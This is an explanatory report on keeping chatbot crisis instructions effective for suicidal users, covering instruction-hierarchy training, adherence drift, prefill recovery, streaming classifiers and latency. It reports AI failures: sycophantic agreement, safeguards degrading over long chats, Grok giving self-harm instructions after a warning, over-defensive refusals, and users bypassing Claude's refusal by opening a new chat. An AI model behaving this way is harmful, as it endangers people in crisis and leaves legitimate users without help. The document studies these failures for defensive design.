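A model that completes 90% of tasks normally and 45% under conflict scores 50%. Averaged over IHEval, McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, RuLES and XIH-Bench, the training raised this score by 34.3 percentage points for the Qwen model and 19.4 for the Gemma model. Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's training set raised it by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma over that set alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, ranging from 1.1 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

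Surprisingly, such artificial puzzles help with realistic tasks in several languages, and the result is more convincing because the gains are consistent across both models. But in a few cases a model scored above 100%, which means it did better when someone tried to interfere. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive defensiveness. They didn't test attacks designed against the trained models, so the gains might shrink against someone who keeps adjusting the request.

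### When the user has a reason to object

Chen and colleagues say their training teaches a model to treat the lower-ranking message as data to be processed under the higher-ranking instruction. Wallace and colleagues likewise trained models to answer as if a conflicting request weren't there. Both methods make sense for planted text and for users trying to extract a password. They are less suitable when a person who has just disclosed suicidal intent asks the model to stop reciting phone numbers. A reply that repeats the number anyway follows the hierarchy, but the user could reasonably conclude that nobody is listening.

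The benchmarks can't detect this problem. A test of the crisis instruction built in the same way would pass the reply that ignored the user and fail one that said, "I'll stop repeating it, and you can ask me for it whenever you want. What happened when you called?" Many people would prefer the second reply, and it might do more to keep the user talking.

The requests in the benchmarks also differ from those in a crisis. McCauley and colleagues mostly chose requests that are harmless in themselves, to separate obedience to the hierarchy from general safety training. In a real disclosure, both affect the response. A model's safety training may make it offer a helpline even without an instruction, in which case adherence would be better than the benchmark suggests. Its training to be warm and to respect the user's wishes could have the opposite effect. The word "safety" can also mislead, because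 in the four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, it refers to preserving access controls and protecting information from people trying to get around the rules.

The timing also differs. When McCauley and colleagues study conflicts with users, they put the rule in the system message, before the user's only request. An injected instruction arrives after a long conversation in which the model has already behaved differently. McCauley and colleagues leave conversations with several user turns to future work because so many other things change as a conversation grows.

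The operator can avoid part of the conflict by anticipating the objection. The longer example instruction could include these lines:

> If the user asks you to stop giving helpline numbers, agree not to repeat them, and say they can ask for one at any time. Don't return to the other task yet. Ask what made the numbers unhelpful, or whether someone could be with them now. If they say they are about to act, give the number again and explain why.

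In Guo and colleagues' formula, this enlarges the set of replies the operator accepts, so that some also satisfy the user. The model no longer has to overrule anyone in the most likely disagreement, but the lines make the instruction longer and leave more to the model's judgement. They are an example, and clinicians would need to decide when the number should return.

To find out whether the instruction works, an operator has to test it on conversations like the ones it is meant for, including some where users object directly, change the subject, claim expertise, get angry, or ask for the cover letter back. A program can check whether the helpline number appears. It is harder to judge whether a reply acknowledges a user's bad experience with a helpline, and another language model may not judge this as reliably as a person. In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the best of the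 22 judge models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 66 out of 100 for spotting violations when the instructions involved a system prompt, compared with 74 for people. The judge models also did worse at checking rules about style and situation than objective ones. A model can do much better when it is given a narrow question and a detailed scoring guide. McCauley and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on all 300 responses they checked.

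Because replies vary, the tests need many of them. If n independent replies contain no failures, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 replies without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. That covers only the kinds of objection in the test, and users in distress will find others.

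## When the conversation is long or has already gone wrong

An operator who tests only single replies can underestimate how often an instruction fails in practice, because a user in crisis may exchange many more messages with the model after the disclosure. Suppose a crisis instruction stays in force and the model follows it in 98% of replies. If each reply were independent of the others, the chance that the model would follow the instruction in all of the next 20 would be

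$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

About a third of conversations would then contain at least one failure.

In reality, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so one failure can make another more likely. Failures then cluster in fewer conversations. Average adherence is 98% if the model fails in every reply of 2% of conversations and never in the others, which leaves 98% of conversations free of failures. It is also 98% if no conversation has more than one failure and 60% have none. A user who gets one reply without a helpline number will probably see the number in the next, while a user who gets failures throughout a conversation may never see it. Operators should therefore measure adherence across whole conversations as well as reply by reply.

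### How the history competes with an instruction

When the user with the cover letter discloses suicidal intent, the model's input already contains about thirty of its own replies. Models learn from text in which a speaker's tone and opinions usually carry over from one paragraph to the next, so the model's next reply is more likely to match its earlier ones than to break with them. An injected instruction has to overcome this tendency.

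The instruction also gets further from the latest message as the conversation continues. If the safety layer adds it once, at message sixty-one, it will be near the middle of a long input forty messages later. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites research in which models answered questions about long inputs best when the relevant passage was near the start or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. The question prompted those models to look for the passage, but nothing similar prompts a model to look for a standing instruction, so the pattern may be different for instructions.

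The model's replies since the disclosure also affect what it writes next. In the previous section's example, the user asked for no more phone numbers and the model agreed, using the suggested reply. Twenty messages later, the history contains that promise and a series of replies without a number. If the user now writes that they are about to act, the instruction requires the model to give the number again, but the recent history makes a reply without it more likely.

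Consistency can also help the operator, because good first replies from the model after the disclosure make good replies more likely later. The first reply therefore deserves more testing than any other.

### Instruction drift in a coding tool

Instruction drift, which Pydantic calls "instruction fade", is a gradual fall in adherence to instructions. McMillan measured it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. One instruction told the model to begin every function (a self-contained block of a program) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". A simple check of the finished code showed whether the models had complied, since they never added the comment in 1,669 functions without the instruction. The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

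McMillan first tested, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether adherence to an instruction depended on the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines), the instruction's position in it (five were tried), the presence of extra files, or a contradiction in another file. None made a detectable difference, and adherence stayed between 60% and 68% in the main comparisons. The evidence of no effect is fairly strong for file length and contradiction. For position, the study could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points. Even a 500-line file is also short compared with the history of some long chats.

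Adherence did fall within sessions. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%, where the odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of failure. If p<sub>1</sub> is adherence at the first function and p<sub>k</sub> is adherence at the k-th, this gives

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times 0.944^{\,k-1}$$

If adherence to a crisis instruction started at 98% and fell at the same rate with each reply, it would be about 94% by the twentieth. An operator might not notice such a small change. But if failures were otherwise independent, the chance of getting through all 20 replies without one would be 48%, compared with 67% if adherence stayed at 98%. Adherence to crisis instructions may decline faster or slower than this, or not at all.

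The decline also varied widely between tasks. Adherence did not decline overall when the model added a login system, but when it built an analytics page, the odds of adherence fell by about 17% with each function. In one type of file for that page, adherence dropped from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while it stayed high in other types of file in the same project. The decline therefore depends on what the model is writing as well as on the amount of text.

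In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and adherence after that was 55%. The model might have been continuing a pattern it had just set, or the harder sessions might have produced both the early omissions and the later ones. A per-reply score can look tolerable even when almost every long session contains a failure. In McMillan's three tasks with many functions, the model complied in 45% to 73% of individual functions, but the figures imply that it followed the instruction throughout in at most about 2% of sessions.

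McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication. It appeared again in a second, larger codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus followed the instruction less often than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 under matched conditions (54.9% against 67.7%). Each session had only one user message, so no user was pushing back. The result shows that adherence can fall as the model's own output accumulates, although a comment in a program is very different from a reply to someone in distress.

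### Repeating the instruction

Repeating the instruction near the end of the input, as Pydantic's tool does, seems an obvious remedy. McMillan recommends software that repeats the rule during a session and automatic checks of the finished code, but the experiment tested neither. Adherence was higher, though, in sessions where the model explicitly mentioned the instruction (72.0%, against 62.8% in other sessions). Restating a rule may help, or the model may just have been more likely to mention the rule in sessions that were already going well.

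An operator can test repetition by copying long conversations and continuing each one in three ways: with no instruction, with an instruction only at the disclosure, and with the same instruction at the disclosure and again just before the latest reply. The difference between the last two would measure how much adherence the repetition restores. The test should include conversations in which the model has already failed, since repetition would be most useful there.

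Even a recent copy of the instruction leaves the model's earlier replies in the input. After the model has promised to stop giving numbers, a plain repetition of "tell them they can call or text 988" conflicts with that promise and doesn't resolve it. A better reminder would address the change in the situation:

> You agreed earlier not to repeat helpline numbers. The user now says they are about to act. Give the number again and briefly explain why.

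To send this, the safety layer has to keep track of what has happened since the disclosure.

### Recovering from earlier replies

Anthropic tested whether its models could recover in conversations that had already drifted. It had newer models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor, and the newer models received these replies as their own through prefilling.

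The table shows how often three models responded appropriately in this test and in Anthropic's two other tests on suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Prefilled real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The gap between the best and worst of the three models is only 1.5 percentage points on single messages but 55 points on prefilled conversations. An operator who chose a model by its single-message score would have had almost no warning of how poorly Opus 4.1 recovered from a bad start.

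Anthropic ran all these tests without its system prompt, so they measure the effect of training and don't show what an injected instruction would add. Opus 4.1 had the most room to improve, but a model that continues a bad conversation in the same way might also be the least responsive to an instruction that arrives partway through. The prefilled test also doesn't predict how often conversations will go wrong. It is most relevant to a model that has already made a mistake or has taken over a conversation from another model.

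The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. When models continued older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so the figures are hard to compare with those in the table. It attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, which users sometimes found excessive, and thinks that reducing pushback in Opus 4.5 probably lowered its score.

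Both problems could occur in the same conversation. Suppose the user with the cover letter had spent an hour saying that no employer would ever want them, and the model had agreed. After the disclosure, the model might give the helpline number as the instruction requires and still go along with the user's hopelessness. A program that checks for the number would count the reply as a success. The crisis instruction could also tell the model to correct anything discouraging it said earlier.

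Newer figures are hard to compare with these. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, which checked whether the model referred people to crisis services and how it presented its own role. A change in grading could also explain why Opus 4.6 scored so far below the 86% Anthropic had reported for its predecessor.

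Newer models don't always improve on this kind of test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6, although that measure concerns alignment in general rather than mental health. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, it performed about as well as the earlier Mythos 5. As with Claude Opus 5, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests in both settings. This is encouraging for operators who rely on such instructions, because it shows they can still help after several turns. But the instructions were there from the start, so the result doesn't show whether guidance added after a disclosure would work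 as well.

### What clinicians found

A single score for appropriate replies can hide changes in the model's behavior. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 mental health clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each client sent seven messages, each revealing one new risk factor, such as a past suicide attempt, hopelessness or a diagnosis of depression. After every reply, the participant recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource, or invited the client to keep talking.

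Across 829 replies, the model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited the client to continue in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh. Over the same messages, the model became more likely to name the risk.

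The study can't show whether length caused this, because each additional message also added a risk factor. It covers only one model, roughly comparable to the older GPT-4o mini, and only one participant rated each reply. Still, it suggests that operators should check for withdrawal separately. An instruction to ask a question would add what this model most often left out.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, criticises Claude in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) for asking follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges. It argues that in sensitive mental health conversations, a chatbot should aim to hand the user over to real-world care quickly rather than keep the conversation going. Judd and colleagues are more worried that users will feel dismissed and stop seeking help. These concerns differ partly because they involve different users,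 since Common Sense Media was testing Claude's suitability for teenagers. For the user with the cover letter, asking whether the sister could come over would address both concerns, because it continues the conversation and directs the user towards another person.

A larger audit, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), shows how much models differ before a conversation has any history. Five models each answered about 2,000 user messages three times, and another model scored the replies from harmful to fully appropriate. For messages with suicidal thoughts, 0.35% of GPT-5-nano's replies and 6.40% of Grok 4 Fast's got the worst score. For self-harm, Grok 4 Fast's share was 17.51%. Many of its harmful replies began with a brief warning but then gave detailed instructions, so a check that only looked for a warning would have passed them.

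The weaker models also fell back on stock phrases. GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, and about 27% of its replies to suicidal messages received middling scores. These replies could have been written for anyone, which is the main disadvantage of a script, and they lack a script's guaranteed wording.

The models had particular trouble with indirect messages, such as questions about methods of self-harm. They sometimes answered these as neutral requests for information even though they could classify the same messages as signs of a crisis. An injected instruction that passes on the classifier's finding could help the models respond appropriately, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent each message without added guidance. They also removed the chatbot's side of any longer conversation and merged the user's messages into one.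 The audit is therefore a useful baseline for choosing a model, but it leaves out the earlier replies that would make a long conversation harder to handle. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, since the judge was within one point of a human rating in 84% of cases, compared with 95% when two people rated the same reply.

### OpenAI's statement and its later changes

After a teenager's suicide led to a lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

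The model doesn't change during a conversation, but its training has less influence on its replies as the input fills with other text, much of which can be the model's own. According to the lawsuit, as reported in the article, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with the teenager, six times as often as he did. If that figure is right, most of the references to suicide in the conversation history came from the model, which would have made further discussion of the subject more likely.

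In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates meant to detect risk that builds up gradually, through subtle or changing cues. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that the work involved "safety summaries" and that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. It is hard to tell how safe the model became without the starting rate. If 39% is a relative increase, the starting rate was at most about 72%, since a higher one would put the new rate above 100%. The test cases may have been unusually difficult, so we can infer little from this result about ordinary use.

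Summaries could help with long histories by placing an old warning sign close to the user's latest message, so the model wouldn't depend on a remark from a hundred messages earlier. But an inaccurate summary could distort every later reply, for example by recording a novelist's dialogue as the novelist's own intention. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so they probably contain occasional errors, which users can't correct if they can't see the summary.

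### When the user opens a new chat

Starting a new chat removes the bad replies from the model's input, but it also removes what the user disclosed. Common Sense Media tested Claude's website and app in January and February 2026, using accounts that represented teenagers. Within a conversation, Claude used earlier signs of distress to interpret later questions that might otherwise have seemed harmless, and it kept directing testers to help when they resisted or changed the subject. But when Claude refused to give information about harmful substances because a tester had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, the tester could open a new chat and get detailed answers straight away, even with Claude's memory features switched on.

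The assessment doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. In its test, the conversation history made Claude cautious, which suggests that a long history doesn't always weaken safeguards. The assessment tested the whole product, including the system prompt and crisis resources, whereas Anthropic's figures come from the model alone.

A safety layer can cover this gap by keeping its own record. If the trigger fired an hour ago, the layer could inject guidance into the new chat even though the history is empty. The guidance should be narrower than the original crisis instruction. If the user has come back to finish the cover letter, the model can help with that while staying careful with questions about medicines or other possible means of self-harm. The operator then has to decide how long to keep a record that someone was suicidal and whether the user can see or delete it. Common Sense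 Media noted the same tension in Claude's editable user profiles, which give people control over their information but also let a teenager delete the details that made Claude more careful.

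## How much delay each intervention adds

Each task a safety layer performs, such as screening a message or looking up an earlier disclosure, can delay the reply. The delay has three parts. Detection is the time the trigger takes to check a text. Time to first token is the time from sending the model a request to receiving the first piece of its reply, much of which is spent processing the input. Generation is the time the model takes to write the rest.

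### One reply under each design

Suppose detection takes 0.15 seconds, the first token arrives after 0.6 seconds, and the model writes 300 tokens at 60 per second, which takes 5 seconds. Real services vary widely in these figures.

| Design | First text appears | Reply is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0.60 s | 5.60 s |
| Script, triggered by the user's message | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Injected instruction, added after detection | 0.75 s | 5.75 s |
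| Reply checked in pieces of 60 tokens | 1.75 s | 5.75 s |
| Whole reply checked before display | 5.75 s | 5.75 s |
| Whole reply rejected, then rewritten with an instruction | 6.35 s | 11.35 s |

With a scripted reply, the user waits only for detection. With an injected instruction, the user waits 0.75 seconds for detection and then the first token. Checking the whole reply before showing it delays the first word by 5.75 seconds (0.6 + 5 + 0.15), because all three parts of the wait come first. If the reply is checked in pieces of 60 tokens, the user waits for one second of writing instead of five. The other pieces follow at one-second intervals, because the model writes each piece while the classifier checks the one before.

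Injection and both kinds of reply check finish at the same moment, so they differ only in when the user can start reading. That difference matters more than the finishing time because people read roughly four words a second and need nearly a minute to read 300 tokens, or about 225 words. A user who gets the first piece after 1.75 seconds will never have to wait for more text, but a full check leaves the screen empty for almost six seconds.

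If pieces contain k tokens, the model writes v tokens a second, detection takes D seconds and the first token takes F seconds, then

$$\text{first text} = F + \frac{k}{v} + D$$

Smaller pieces make the first text appear sooner. With 10-token pieces, it would appear after about 0.92 seconds. But below 9 tokens in this example, each piece takes longer to check than to write, so the checks fall behind and the delay grows with every piece. Short pieces also give the classifier less text to judge.

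GOV.UK Chat's team combined its checks in one model call partly to save time. An operator could instead run separate calls at the same time and wait only for the slowest, but this would use more of the provider's request limit. *Output guardrails* lists that among the drawbacks of separate calls.

### Checking the message while the model starts work

The safety layer can send the user's message to the classifier and the model at the same time and hold back the model's text until the classifier has finished. In the example, the classifier finishes at 0.15 seconds and the model produces no text before 0.6 seconds, so a user whose message doesn't set off the trigger waits no longer than they would without a safety layer.

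If the trigger fires, the safety layer cancels the request to the model. It can then show a script at once or send a new request with an instruction added. The new request produces its first token at 0.75 seconds. The flagged user waits as long as they would if the two steps had run in sequence.

The trigger described earlier, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 7%, would fire on 7,083 of 100,000 messages if one in a thousand came from a user at risk. Running the steps in sequence delays all 100,000 replies by 0.15 seconds. Running them in parallel delays only 7,083 replies, but the server also starts 7,083 replies that nobody will read. If the server cancels these early, it wastes little more than the computation used to process the input, though for a conversation of sixty messages that may be most of the computation for the reply.

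A slower detector that takes 1.5 seconds, perhaps because it reads the whole conversation, would decide after the model had written 54 tokens. The operator can hold those tokens back, which makes every user wait 1.5 seconds for the first text, or show them and risk the detector triggering after the user has seen them. A model that reasons at length before it replies leaves more time for detection, since its first visible word comes later anyway.

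*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) calls the period between showing text and finishing the check an exposure window. The user loses little beyond a consistent tone if the 54 tokens shown in that window are sympathetic, but if they name a method of suicide, deleting them from the screen can't undo the exposure.

The window can also be longer than the operator intended. Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past a system of classifiers guarding one of its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier flagged harmful text in one submission, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so the submission seemed to have defeated the system completely. At 60 tokens a second, that is about two seconds of writing, or nearly a hundred words. An operator should therefore test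 when text stops reaching the user's screen as well as when the classifier fires.

### Checking the reply as the model writes it

Yu and colleagues estimated what sentence-by-sentence checks cost by replaying stored replies at different speeds. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and their guard model needed 36 milliseconds for each check. They compared three schedules, counting the delay at the end of a reply that no check had stopped:

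- One check after the full reply added 36 milliseconds.
- Pausing the model for a check after every piece added 576 milliseconds, since 16 checks ran one after another.
- Checking each piece while the model wrote the next added 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because only the last check had no writing to overlap with.

At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote each piece slightly faster than the guard could check it, and the parallel schedule added only 102.5 milliseconds. These results come from a simulation that leaves out delays from busy servers and from passing text between machines. The comparison also understates the wait a user would notice with a single final check, because if the operator holds back the text, the user sees nothing until the whole reply is finished.

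Stopping a reply as soon as it fails a check saves time. On five test sets, Yu and colleagues' guard first flagged harmful replies as unsafe after reading 5% to 27% of the text, which saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, or about 1 to 7.5 seconds of writing at the example's speed. This saving makes rewriting a reply much more practical. If the first 60-token piece fails its check at 1.75 seconds, the safety layer can add an instruction and have a new first token at 2.35 seconds, compared with 6.35 seconds in the table. The user sees only the new reply because the rejected piece never left the buffer.

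Other guards score every token. Kavumba and colleagues timed seven versions of their guard, StreamGuard, on the same type of graphics processor as the models it would monitor. A decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds to write each token and one with 70 billion took 99.2, so every version could keep up with both models, though the slowest barely kept up with the smaller one. An operator whose guard runs on a different server would have to add the time that text takes to travel between the servers.

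A guard that keeps pace can still fire too late, because harmful text may become recognisable only once the user can read it. StreamGuard tries to avoid this by forecasting. For each partial reply in its training data, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each. Another guard model, O, scored every completed reply for harm from 0 to 1, and the average became the target:

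$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} O\left(x,\; y_{\leq t} + \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here x is the user's message, y<sub>≤t</sub> is the reply up to token t, and ỹ<sup>(m)</sup> is one of the 16 continuations. A reply that so far contains only a promise of instructions for a bomb gets a high target because most continuations of it are harmful.

On 813 harmful replies, the largest StreamGuard model fired by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, fired later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size that detects when a reply has already become harmful, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Counting a guard as on time if it fires by the end of that sentence is generous, because without a buffer the user could have read nearly all of it, and in 91% of the test cases it was the first sentence of the reply. A version of StreamGuard trained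 on the worst continuation instead of the average fired on time more often (95.1%), but its false alarm rate on harmless replies that resemble harmful ones rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

Guards that score every token usually need some protection against a single odd score. Kavumba and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe scores in a row. This helps avoid cutting off a good reply and adds only one token of delay, about 17 milliseconds in the example.

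### The computing cost of Constitutional Classifiers

A check that adds no visible delay still uses computing power. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another that scored the reply at every token and stopped the stream when a score passed the threshold. Sharma and colleagues reported that the system added 23.7% to the computation, which doesn't mean that replies took 23.7% longer to arrive. They designed it to preserve streaming and a short time to first token.

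The 2025 system judged the reply without the user's message, and attackers exploited this by having the model answer in code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with what the user asked. The same change would help in a crisis, where a reply such as "Yes, that would be enough" is alarming only beside the question. It made the system more expensive, and the researchers then looked for savings. Their table gives each system's overhead as a percentage of the previous generation's:

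| System | Relative computing overhead | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings come partly from reserving the expensive classifier for suspicious exchanges. If a cheap check costs a fraction k of the expensive one and passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

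$$\text{cost} = k + e$$

as a fraction of running the expensive check on everything. In the first two-stage system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Newer models and faster software accounted for much of the remaining fall from 150% to 27.8%.

The lighter classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of the 0.43 because it reads everything. The final system replaces it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe therefore adds so little compute that k is practically zero. It passed on about 5.5% of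 traffic, so the total compute is about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the one in the table.

If the previous generation's overhead was close to the 23.7% from 2025, the final system adds less than 1% to the computation. This is a rough estimate because the systems in the two papers guarded different models. The final system was also the hardest of the four to attack. But only a company that runs the model can use a probe, because a probe reads the model's internal activations, and an operator who rents a model through an API doesn't receive them. Such an operator can still put a classifier that uses little computation in front of one that uses more. For suicide risk, this design also has the advantage that a false alarm from the first classifier triggers a second check without interrupting anyone.

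### When the assistant speaks

A voice assistant has more time to check its words than a chatbot, because speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, the 300-token reply takes about 90 seconds to say. An assistant that writes text and then converts it to speech could write and check a 15-word opening sentence in about 1.1 seconds and begin to speak soon after. By 5.75 seconds, when the model has finished writing and the safety layer has checked the whole reply, the assistant would have spoken about 12 of those words.

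The safety layer rarely needs to interrupt a sentence if it checks each one before the voice starts speaking it. If a later sentence fails, the voice can finish the current one and move to the replacement. Without those checks, the software has to stop the sound, discard any audio waiting on the user's device, and start speaking again. A person who has just disclosed suicidal intent might feel hung up on if the voice breaks off mid-word.

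Interruptions also make it harder to keep the conversation history accurate. The model's text can be 200 words ahead of the voice, so if the voice stops early, the software has to cut the history back to the words the user heard. Users interrupt too, so the software needs this correction even when the safety layer does nothing.

Delays are harder to tolerate in a voice call than in a text chat. A text chatbot can show a moving symbol for six seconds, but a caller who hears nothing for that long may think the line has dropped. A short spoken phrase, such as "I'm here, give me a moment", would fill the silence, as long as it doesn't imply that a person is listening.

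Some assistants generate audio directly, without writing text first. Yu and colleagues, who tested only text, point out that harmful content in audio may build up with no clear sentence boundaries, so a guard would need another way to divide the audio. The operator could transcribe the audio and check the transcript, but that adds a step and loses the tone of voice.

### Prompt caching

Longer conversations increase the time to first token, since the model has to process the whole input before it can write. Many providers offer prompt caching to reduce this delay. The server stores the results of processing an input and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text.

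Reuse works only up to the first difference. When a model processes a token, the result depends on that token and on everything before it. A new word in the opening system message therefore changes the results for every later token, even where the later text is the same, and the server has to compute them all again. If r is the number of input tokens the server can process in a second, the time this takes is roughly

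$$\text{processing time} \approx \frac{\text{tokens from the first difference onwards}}{r}$$

Suppose the sixty messages with the cover letter come to 12,000 tokens, the crisis instruction has 250, and the server processes 10,000 tokens a second. Adding the instruction to the opening system message means processing about 12,250 tokens, which takes about 1.2 seconds. Adding it after the latest message takes about 0.03 seconds, because the server processes only the instruction and that message. This position also helps adherence, because it puts the instruction closest to the reply.

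Pydantic designed its reminder tool to limit how much text the server has to reprocess. The tool marks a point just before the reminder, and the server stores everything up to that mark. A reminder for a single request disappears from the next one, but the stored part remains valid because the reminder came after the mark. The server then has to process only the model's last reply and whatever has followed it.

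Deleting an old instruction from the middle of the history makes the server reprocess everything after it, though the stored results for the text before it remain valid. This is another reason to end a crisis mode by adding a new message rather than by deleting the old instruction. Caching also helps after a parallel check has fired. The replacement request differs from the cancelled one only in the added instruction, so it can start faster if the server has already stored the conversation they share.

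Cached results expire after a set time, and Pydantic's tool lets the developer choose five minutes or an hour. If the user with the cover letter stops typing for ten minutes after the disclosure, a five-minute cache will have expired, and the next reply will start more slowly no matter where the operator puts the instruction.

### What the injected text itself costs

A server can process many input tokens together, but a model generates output one token at a time, so an instruction takes much less time to read than to write. If the operator wrote the instruction in advance, the safety layer only has to pick the right text, which takes almost no time. If a second model writes guidance for each conversation, the user also has to wait for that guidance to be written.

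In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the short risk reports that one method puts ahead of the user's message. The reports averaged about 28 tokens when a guard model judged the message in a single pass. When an agent investigated the message in several steps, they averaged 186 tokens with one underlying model and 303 with another.

At the example's 60 tokens a second, writing 28 tokens would take half a second, 186 about three seconds and 303 about five. These token counts leave out the time the agent spends running its tools before it writes the report. The agent often stopped more attacks, but three to five seconds before the main model starts is a long wait for a user in crisis. An operator can make that wait less common by reserving the agent for messages that a fast classifier can't settle.

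Pydantic's model-written reminder adds a similar delay because, by default, it makes an extra model call on every request. Pydantic suggests limiting it to, for example, every tenth request. If the model that writes the reminder fails, the tool falls back on a simpler reminder so that the user still gets a reply. A safety layer could likewise fall back on a prewritten crisis instruction.

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, timed whole replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without their safety layer, which adds prewritten guidance to the system message. Replies took a mean of 4.8 seconds without the layer, 5.1 seconds with a version that added about 1,500 characters, and 6.1 seconds with one that added about 2,000. Detection matched patterns in the text without an extra model call, so it probably contributed very little to the delay.

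A model needs less than the extra second between the two versions to read 500 more characters (roughly 125 tokens). Longer replies are a more likely cause, because the second version refused fewer harmless tasks that involved tools (72.2%, against 88.9% for the first), and a full answer usually takes longer to write than a refusal. Changes in how busy the service was could also have contributed, and an average time for the whole reply can't separate these causes. The test requests were also too short to show the delay in a long chat, where guidance that changes with each message would keep altering the start of the input and prevent the server from reusing its stored results.

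An instruction can make a reply finish sooner by making it shorter. The example crisis instruction limits the model to 120 words, or about 160 tokens. At 60 tokens a second, the model would finish 3.4 seconds after the user's message, including detection. Without any intervention, the 300-token reply would take 5.6 seconds.

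## Choosing between the two and combining them

Most crisis interventions go to people who were never in danger, so the choice between a script and an injected instruction depends partly on how each affects them. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, and 0.1% of them come from someone in a real crisis. Its trigger is better than the one in the earlier examples, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 950 of the 1,000 crisis messages but also fires on 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged messages come from someone in crisis.

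| Intervention | The 950 people in crisis | The 9,990 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Script | All see the approved text and the number, but no personal reply | All lose the answer they asked for |
| Injected instruction | Most see the number in a reply that fits the conversation, and some don't see it | Most get an answer, perhaps a more cautious one |
| Separate notice | All see the number beside the model's own reply, good or bad | All get their answer and a notice to dismiss |

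The 50 people whom the trigger misses get the model's ordinary reply in every case.

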